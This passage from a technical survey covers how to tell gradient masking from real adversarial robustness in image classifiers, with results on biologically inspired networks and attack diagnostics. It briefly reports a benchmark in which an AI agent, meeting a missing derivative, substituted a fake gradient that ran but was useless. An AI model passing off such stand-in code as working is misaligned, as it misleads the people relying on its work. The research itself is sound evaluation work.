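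The SoftHebb network was 97.8% accurate on MNIST, compared with 98.65% for a network of the same size trained with backpropagation. Moraitis and colleagues attacked both with 200 steps of PGD and five random restarts, after checking that more steps made little difference. The backpropagation network's accuracy fell to about 50% at a perturbation limit of 16/255. SoftHebb's fell to about the same level at 64/255, where the backpropagation network's accuracy was already zero.

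The hidden softmax is far from saturated, so it is unlikely to make the gradient vanish, even though it uses powers of 1,000 instead of powers of $e$. Its similarities are cosines, which lie between 0 and 1 when the images and weights have no negative values. If the biases are equal, one unit can therefore have at most 1,000 times the activity of another, and with 2,000 units the strongest gets at most about a third of the total. The final layer could still produce large logits, but its training on cross-entropy makes extreme values less likely.

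Other evidence suggests that the gradient is useful to attacks. Accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation limit grows, and the strongest attacks on SoftHebb change the digits recognisably, making a 4 look like a 0, for example. An attack with a broken gradient would be unlikely to produce a convincing digit. Moraitis and colleagues trained a network with the same hidden softmax by backpropagation, and it was much less robust, so the softmax alone does not explain SoftHebb's robustness.

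The SoftHebb paper did not report a CW attack, a gradient-free attack or transferred examples, any of which could reveal a problem that PGD on the loss had missed. For now, the evidence of some real robustness is better for SoftHebb than for the feedback-alignment networks. But SoftHebb's accuracy fell to about half at a limit of 0.25, whereas the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 88% at the usual limit of 0.3.

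### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation trains networks whose layers influence each other in both directions. To classify an image, the network repeatedly updates the activity of every layer until it settles into a steady state. Training compares steady states. In one version, the trainer nudges the output slightly towards the right answer, lets the network settle, then nudges it slightly away and lets it settle again. Let $\Phi$ be the function that governs the activity, and let $G(\beta)$ be its derivative with respect to the weights, taken at the steady state that the network reaches under a nudge of strength $\beta$. The update is

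$$\frac{G(\beta) - G(-\beta)}{2\beta}.$$

Equilibrium propagation updates each weight using only the activity of the layers it connects. The update depends on how that activity differs before and after the output is nudged towards the target. For small nudges, this difference approximates the gradient of the loss. The method is therefore mostly another way to estimate that gradient, and the premise that training follows no loss gradient barely applies to it.

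A gradient-based attack has to differentiate through all the updates. Similarly long chains made the gradient vanish in some of the defences described earlier, so $J_f$ is the factor most likely to vanish here. However, the image stays connected to the first layer at every update, so a path of only a few steps always links the pixels to the final output. Contributions to the gradient from the last few updates can therefore survive even if those from early updates vanish.

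In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) checked for vanishing gradients by running PGD through between 10 and 70 updates. If a longer chain of updates made the gradient vanish, the attack should have weakened. Instead, it grew stronger and then levelled off, with almost the same results at 60 and 70 updates. This is good evidence that the gradient does not vanish with depth, but it does not show whether the loss was suitable or whether PGD, which they ran for only 20 steps, ran for long enough.

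They also ran AutoAttack on the networks, and Square Attack on 600 images from each dataset. The comparison below is with a four-layer convolutional network trained by backpropagation.

| Attack | Limit | Backpropagation | Equilibrium propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 62% | 81% |
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 13% | 47% |
| Square Attack, CIFAR-100 | 3/255 | 42% | 55% |
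| Square Attack, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 12% | 24% |
| AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | 3/255 | 15% | 27% |
| AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 7% | 6% |

Unlike feedback alignment, equilibrium propagation did better under a gradient-free attack, so broken gradients cannot explain its whole advantage. But on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack removed that advantage at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The network seems to have some extra robustness to very small changes but little or none to larger ones.

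The table leaves out AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 because those results are doubtful. The paper lists accuracies of 86%, 63%, 44% and 15% at four limits, and the same four figures for PGD with a Euclidean limit. This may be a copying error, since the attacks and distance measures differ and no other network in the comparison has matching rows. Mansingh and colleagues cite the similarity between AutoAttack and PGD as evidence against masking, and that argument would need rechecking if the figures are wrong. Other entries are inconsistent too. For example, one adversarially trained network has higher accuracy under a weak PGD attack (79%) than on clean images (74%).

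Equilibrium propagation networks are the only biologically inspired networks that researchers tested with the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-100, with the largest weight on misclassification, the attack left 29% accuracy for equilibrium propagation and 2% for the backpropagation network. The full Carlini-Wagner attack has no perturbation limit, so the 29% accuracy means that the search failed on those images. Mansingh and colleagues report 20 steps for their gradient-based attacks, whereas Carlini and Wagner used thousands. AutoAttack's DLR loss gives a better idea of what changing the loss can do, and it would also be useful to test PGD with the CW loss at a fixed perturbation limit.

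Mansingh and colleagues raise a related concern about deep equilibrium models, which also settle into a steady state. Earlier evaluations had attacked these models with approximate gradients, and the models turned out not to be robust without adversarial training or other additions.

### Sign activations and the 0-1 loss

A single attack step fooled the linear classifiers at the start of this section, even though their training used no gradient. Xue and colleagues also trained networks with a hidden layer of 20 units, each of which outputs only the sign of its weighted sum. Gradient-based attacks can fail on these networks because a sign unit's output is constant except where it jumps between its two values, which makes $J_f$ zero almost everywhere. This is true however the weights were chosen, so the lack of a gradient in training is not the cause.

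The networks were trained by stochastic coordinate descent. At each step, the algorithm picks a random set of weights, changes them one at a time by a fixed amount, and keeps the change that removes the most errors. Different starting points give quite different networks, so the final classifier usually takes a majority vote over many of them.

Because these networks give an attacker no gradient to follow, Xue and colleagues designed a simple white-box attack. It takes one hidden unit at a time, shifts the image by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that should flip that unit, and stops if the classifier makes an error. It never tries to flip several units together. The table compares this attack with adversarial examples made on other models, with both tested on a single sign network that separates two classes.

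| Source of the adversarial examples | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 0.0625 | ImageNet subset, 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 84.2% | 68.7% |
| The sign network itself | 69.5% | 66.9% | 35.7% |
| A sigmoid network | 42.3% | 63.7% | 52.3% |
| A linear support vector machine | 43.5% | 70.1% | 53.8% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made using a sigmoid network reduced the sign network's accuracy more than the white-box attack, which used the sign network's own weights. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their white-box attack may not be the most powerful one.

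The networks still kept much more accuracy on the transferred examples than ordinary models did, so they may have some real robustness. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, tested for this with attacks that need no gradient from the target. In one, a substitute-model attack on two CIFAR-10 classes with a perturbation limit of 0.125, a vote of 100 sign networks kept about 40% accuracy. Votes of sigmoid networks and of binarised networks kept almost none. Binarised networks also have sign activations, so these activations alone were not enough to stop the attack, and the training method may have contributed.

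However, a substitute attack depends on how closely the substitute matches the target. The substitute here was a smooth network, and sign networks trained from different starting points share few adversarial examples even with each other. The attack may have failed because the substitute was a poor match.

The same paper uses the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump to estimate the smallest change that fools each classifier. For one image, the Boundary Attack had to change pixels by up to 0.58 on the sign networks and 0.08 on the sigmoid networks. HopSkipJump reduced these figures to 0.16 and 0.03. The Boundary Attack's estimate for the sign networks was therefore more than three times too large, which is a reason to treat HopSkipJump's estimate with caution. On four further images, the average was 0.14 for the sign networks and 0.063 for the sigmoid networks, but the two types barely differed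 on one of the four. These results are weak evidence because they cover only five images and the searches were cut short to save time.

Xue and Roshan (2024), in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks on 01 loss sign activation*, tested text classifiers with TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with similar ones until the classifier errs. On film reviews, it reduced a sigmoid network's accuracy from 85% to zero, while a vote of eight sign networks kept 51%. But TextFooler identifies important words from changes in the output probabilities, and the sign networks' combined output is only a count of votes. With eight voters, the score has just nine possible values, so many word changes do not alter it. Xue and Roshan give this as one reason for the result. An unchanged score is a black-box counterpart of a flat gradient, since it does not show whether a word change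 has brought the classifier closer to an error.

Another of their experiments shows that neither the 0-1 loss nor the voting guarantees robustness. A convolutional version with the same loss, sign activations and eight votes fell from 84.9% accuracy to 0.2% on the film reviews when attacked with TextFooler. Changing how the network combines information across a document, from averaging to counting the positive signals, raised accuracy under attack to 67.9%. The experiment does not show whether the new version is harder to fool or only harder for TextFooler to search.

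None of these comparisons uses a CW loss, which would not help by itself because its gradient would still pass through the flat sign units. A stronger white-box attack would apply BPDA to the sign units and sum the gradients of all the networks in the vote. The CW loss could then compare the classes' total scores. Similar modified gradient attacks have reduced binary networks to zero accuracy. Xue and Roshan mention that a public challenge to break their CIFAR-10 models remained undefeated in 2024, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried and which attacks they used.

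### Training by constraints

The most literal case of training without a loss is to replace the loss with conditions that the network must satisfy. Elser (2019), in *Learning Without Loss*, borrowed this approach from phase retrieval, a method for reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. Some conditions require each unit's output to match its inputs and weights, and others require the last layer to give the right answer for every training image. The algorithm divides the conditions into two sets, $A$ and $B$, and searches for a point $x$ that satisfies both. In this case $x$ includes the weights and the activity of every unit. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ move a point to the nearest one that satisfies each set, the search follows

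$$P_B(2P_A(x) - x) - P_A(x).$$

Elser points out that this expression is not the gradient of any function. It becomes zero only when the search has found a solution.

Bergmeister, Lal and colleagues (2026), in *A Projection-Based Framework for Gradient-Free and Parallel Learning*, built general software for this kind of training and applied it to standard networks with ReLU units. They prove that weights that satisfy all the conditions exactly would also minimise the usual training loss. In practice the method finds approximate solutions, and its networks were less accurate than those trained with the gradient-based optimiser Adam.

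Neither paper presents its method as a defence, and the experiments of Bergmeister and colleagues concentrate on accuracy and speed. How an attack would fare against a network trained by projections depends on the network's units. A ReLU network has an ordinary input gradient, so PGD should work on it as usual, with the CW loss as a precaution in case the logits are large. Because training by projections never needs the units' derivatives, it can also use units that jump between fixed values. A network of such units would have the same zero gradient as the sign networks, and an attacker would have to replace the units' derivatives before the choice of loss made any difference.

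## How to tell a broken gradient from real robustness

Athalye and colleagues listed five kinds of result that suggest a bad gradient. None of them should occur when an attack searches well, so any one is a good reason to distrust the measured robustness, though it does not show where in the chain rule the fault lies.

### Five warning signs

**One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** More steps should make an attack stronger, so if they don't, the iterative attack has probably become stuck at a local optimum. This happened with Saito and Roy's codeword network.

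**Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** Black-box attacks succeeded more often than white-box attacks against thermometer encoding, which should never happen because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

**Attacks with unlimited perturbations do not always succeed.** With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. In Gomes's tests, unlimited PGD reduced every network to zero accuracy except the one trained with Adversarial Interpolation, which kept 4%.

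**A larger limit does not help the attack.** A larger box contains the smaller one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit grows, and a much larger limit should lower it considerably. The results of the cross-entropy attacks on the ballot networks did not fit this pattern.

Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points in the box to look for adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. In the earlier linear model with 3,072 inputs, a random change typically shifts the output by only about 0.01, compared with nearly 1 for a signed gradient step. Random sampling can therefore succeed only on images very close to the decision boundary, which a working gradient attack would break easily. It would quickly expose the rounding step in front of the four-pixel model, but on real images it will usually find nothing, whether or not the gradient works.

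### Why passing all five proves little

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the list as a test anyway and offers a counterexample.

Their example is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds Gaussian noise inside the network. It replaces a value $v_i$ with

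$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the noise and adversarial training sets its strength, $\alpha_i$. Popovic and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them with ten steps of PGD and five random restarts. They repeated the attack with each gradient averaged over 25 draws of the noise. The table gives accuracy at a limit of 4/255.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD with EOT |
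|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | not needed |
| Noise in weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise in weights, one strength per channel | 82.54% | 72.68% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Noise in layer outputs, one strength per layer | 82.08% | 67.32% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add 4 to 12 points of robustness. With averaging, all five versions that Popovic and colleagues tested were less robust than the network without noise. They took the claim that the defence passes the five checks from its original paper, and did not report running the checks on their own networks. Their results still show how such a defence could pass. The noise made each gradient less accurate but still useful, so PGD did more damage than FGSM, as it should.

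Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but accept that this would still miss some cases. Feature Scattering is probably one, because it changes how a network is trained and adds no randomness when the network runs. In Gomes's tests on this network, PGD was a stronger attack than FGSM, leaving 67.5% accuracy rather than 71.5%, and it reduced accuracy to zero when the perturbation size was unlimited. The black-box attack SPSA did about as well as PGD, leaving 67.0%. But AutoAttack left only 39.0%. Imbalanced gradients, which Ma and colleagues found in this network, probably explain the gap.

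Doubling the limit to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by only 6 points, which hinted at masking, since the nine published networks without signs of it lost 26 to 34 points. The original list includes checking whether a larger limit helps the attack, but how much it helps is also informative.

### How recent papers use such checks

Tests for obfuscation are still common in papers that propose defences. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Zhang, Hu and Min, 2025) devotes one of its four groups of experiments to them. Spiking networks need particular care because their units either fire or do not, so a gradient-based attack has to use a substitute for the derivative.

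In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) argue more explicitly from the warning signs. They attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking object detector, by lowering the sum of its confidence scores. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 cut its average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 0.528 to 0.042, but removed only 29% of its detections. Auto-PGD with 100 steps removed 89% of detections but left average precision at 0.056, so the stronger attack reduced accuracy slightly less.

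Kang and Baek acknowledge that this resembles obfuscated gradients but reject that explanation for three reasons. Transferred examples had little effect, a separate attack on the units' internal state worked only on this kind of detector, and PGD removed more detections when given more steps. The last reason is the best, because it suggests that the gradient helped the attack lower its loss. However, that loss does not measure precision, so lowering it further does not necessarily reduce precision further.

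In Kang and Baek's results, however, raising the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 reduced the share of detections removed by the ten-step attack from 75.4% to 29.0%. A larger limit should not weaken an attack, so the ten-step attack was probably searching badly. Weak optimisation could therefore explain many of the surviving detections, which Kang and Baek attribute to the detector's design.

### Checking the computed gradient

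A finite-difference test compares the gradient that the software returns with measured changes in the loss. For a direction $v$ and a small distance $\eta$, the computed slope $v^\top \nabla_x L$ should be close to

$$\frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}.$$

Running the test on the whole classifier checks the product of all three chain-rule factors. An evaluator can also test one stage at a time. Changing the logits and measuring the loss tests $\nabla_z L$, changing the network's input and measuring a logit tests $J_f$, and changing the raw image and measuring the preprocessor's output tests $J_g$.

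A finite-difference check is a good way to catch the feedback-alignment mistake. In the four-pixel example, the random backward weights gave a margin gradient of $(2, 1, -2, -2)$. But raising the third pixel by 0.01 raises the margin by 0.01, so the true slope for that pixel is 1, not $-2$.

The test detects incorrect derivatives but can miss derivatives that are correct yet useless to an attack. If the four-pixel model has a step that rounds to the nearest tenth, a change of 0.01 has no effect, and the measured slope of zero agrees with the computed one. A larger $\eta$ reveals the problem. Moving by 0.1 along $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$ gives a margin of $-0.2$, and moving by 0.1 the other way gives 1.2, so the average slope is $-7$. A model with a saturated softmax can also pass the test, because the loss may round to zero at both points.

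For a randomised defence, both measurements need the same random draw. Otherwise the difference caused by the draws, divided by a small $2\eta$, can be much larger than the slope.

Guesmi and Shafique used this test to rule out obfuscation in DRIFT, their defence with trained filters. On a vision transformer, they measured slopes along random directions of length 1 and found median mismatches of 0.005 to 0.008 between the measured and computed slopes, which they considered small. But the median length of the gradient was 1.67. If the images had the usual 150,528 colour values, the typical slope in a random direction would be only $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.004. A computed gradient of zero would therefore have produced mismatches about as small. Measuring along the gradient itself, where the slope should be about 1.67, would be a much stronger test.

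### Plotting the loss

A loss-surface plot shows the loss at many points around an image, and therefore whether the loss has a shape that a correct gradient could follow. It uses only forward passes, so it does not check any computed derivative. Plotting the margin as well as cross-entropy helps locate the fault. If the margin slopes smoothly while cross-entropy is flat, the problem is in $\nabla_z L$. If both are flat or jagged, it is in $J_f$ or $J_g$.

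The plot also has to cover the region that the attack searches. Guesmi and Shafique plotted DRIFT's loss along two random directions of length 1, up to a distance of 3/255 each way, and found a smooth, nearly flat surface. Moving that far changes the average colour value by less than a hundredth of one level on the 0–255 scale, and almost any differentiable function looks smooth at that scale. Their attacks could change every value by four levels, which is about 500 times as far in Euclidean distance.

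Gomes instead plotted the loss along the gradient. On an undefended network, the loss rose quickly and stayed high, while on a robust network it rose much less. On masked networks, it rose sharply near the image and then fell, so a full-length step went past the peak.

### Measuring masking

Gomes also tried to quantify masking. One measure is the cosine similarity between the perturbations from FGSM and ten-step PGD, and another, PGD collinearity, is the average cosine similarity between PGD's total perturbations at successive steps. Both depend on the direction of the whole gradient product. The linearisation error compares a logit after a perturbation with the value predicted from its gradient. It leaves out the loss, so it depends on $J_f$, together with $J_g$ if there is a preprocessor.

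| Training | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 |
| On PGD examples, 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| On FGSM examples, 16/255 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 11.28 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 |
| Feature Scattering | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 |

The figures are for a limit of 8/255, except for collinearity, for which Gomes lists no limit. Both similarity measures distinguish the masked networks, including Feature Scattering, from the other defended networks. The average gradient length would not have distinguished them, since it was 0.021 for Feature Scattering and 0.020 for the network trained on PGD examples.

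A poor score does not prove that an attack has failed, though. The ordinary network scores as badly as the one trained on FGSM examples, yet PGD breaks both completely. Gomes notes that the scores also depend on the architecture, so evaluators need a robust network of the same type for comparison.

### A diagnostic order

The most direct way to locate a fault is to repair one part of the attack at a time and see whether accuracy falls. The attack should first have enough steps, several random starts and code that keeps the best point it finds. Each comparison should use the same number of gradient computations where possible. The loss is easy to change, so it is a sensible place to start before working back towards the pixels.

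| Change | If accuracy falls sharply | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the logits so that the top two are 1 apart | The softmax had saturated, so $\nabla_z L$ was too small | Saturation is not the only problem, if it is one at all |
| Use the CW loss, then target each wrong class | The old loss gave the wrong classes or logits too much weight | The loss may be suitable, or a fault further back may hide the benefit |
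| Correct the backward pass or use BPDA | $J_f$ or $J_g$ was missing or wrong | The derivatives may be sound, or the stand-in may be poor |
| Average over more random draws | $J_f$ or $J_g$ varied too much between draws | The attack already averages enough, or the average gradient is misleading |
| Run a gradient-free attack | A fault remains somewhere in the gradient attack | This is weak evidence of robustness |

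The evaluator should keep each successful repair and then repeat the earlier checks, because one fault can hide another. Suppose the four-pixel model rounds its input and multiplies its logits by 220. The CW loss alone fails because the rounding has zero slope, and BPDA alone fails because the softmax has saturated. An attack that uses both finds the adversarial example in one step.

A gradient-free attack comes last because it can reveal a fault without locating it. Square Attack and transferred examples revealed a fault in this way for feedback alignment. A failed gradient-free attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, as the early evaluation of DiffPure showed.

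Changing the loss is informative even for a defence with smooth derivatives. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a small module that rescales a network's activations. They designed it to be differentiable, partly to avoid gradient obfuscation. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | PGD, cross-entropy, 20 steps | CW attack, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
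|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.12% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| Trained with the module, then tested without it | 51.56% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Trained and tested with the module | 58.66% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under the cross-entropy attack, but only 0.7 under the CW attack and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the apparent benefit of running it comes from weakening the cross-entropy attack. Training with the module still seems to help, since the network is still 2.4 points better under AutoAttack with the module switched off. Rescaling the logits during the cross-entropy attack would help show whether the module mainly changes their scale.

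### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

A defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) shows how several faults can combine. It makes copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them to a network with classifiers attached to several layers. To combine the layers' logits, a rule called CrossMax subtracts the highest logit in each layer, then the highest remaining value for each class across the layers. Each class's final score is its third-highest value. The defence seemed to reach about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

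In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and found a surface full of spikes. Fixing the random draws made it much smoother but left a large local minimum. Averaging over many draws also smoothed it at a large scale, though small spikes remained.

They also tested whether the original attack could find examples that were certain to exist. Following a method devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, they replaced the network's final layer and trained the new one so that every image had a nearby point with a different label. The original attack passed only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the robustness claim. The test replaces the final layer, so it might miss a softmax that only the original layer saturates.

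The table shows how accuracy fell as the attack got stronger. The evaluators trained the models with the official code and attacked them on 100 test images per dataset, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
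| With EOT as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more draws, adjusted steps and the CW loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with an average repaired $J_f$ and produced the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row combines several changes, so it does not isolate the effect of the CW loss. But the CW loss was not essential, because a separate Auto-PGD attack that kept cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 13.8% and 15.9%. That attack also replaced CrossMax, averaged over 100 draws, and used a larger perturbation limit in its early steps before returning to 8/255. Combining the two attacks lowered accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%.

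Large, unrestricted attacks on the defence produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which had been one reason to believe in it. Robust networks often have this property, but Zhang and colleagues found that it does not guarantee robustness to small changes. The recognisable digits that attacks on SoftHebb produce are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they might seem.

In the evaluators' first version, a bug made each stage of the attack measure its perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the final changes could be up to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and in the corrected version the evaluators saved the adversarial examples and used a separate program to test them against the original images and defence. Evaluators should do this routinely, because a bug in an attack can make a defence look weaker than it is.

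### Can AI agents do the evaluation?

Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a new defence now mostly requires careful use of known methods rather than new ideas. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. They found 211 suitable papers with public code but could run the code from only 46. These gave 51 implementations, and they added 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half of what it is without an attack. Some real-world defences may be robust enough to make this impossible, so the highest achievable score could be below 100%.

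In the tests from March 2025, the agents worked through four stages. The best agent on real-world code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51 implementations:

| Stage completed | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Build a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Build a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Missing derivatives were a common obstacle. In one case, the agent wrapped a non-differentiable step in code that returned the sum of the input pixels as its gradient, which was nonzero but useless for an attack. Agents that could take PGD steps but faced an obfuscated gradient never identified the right repair. Giving agents a published attack on the defence did not significantly improve the results.

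Scores had risen by July 2025, when *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course exercises and 30% of the real-world defences. The best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. These scores probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed white-box methods for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods.
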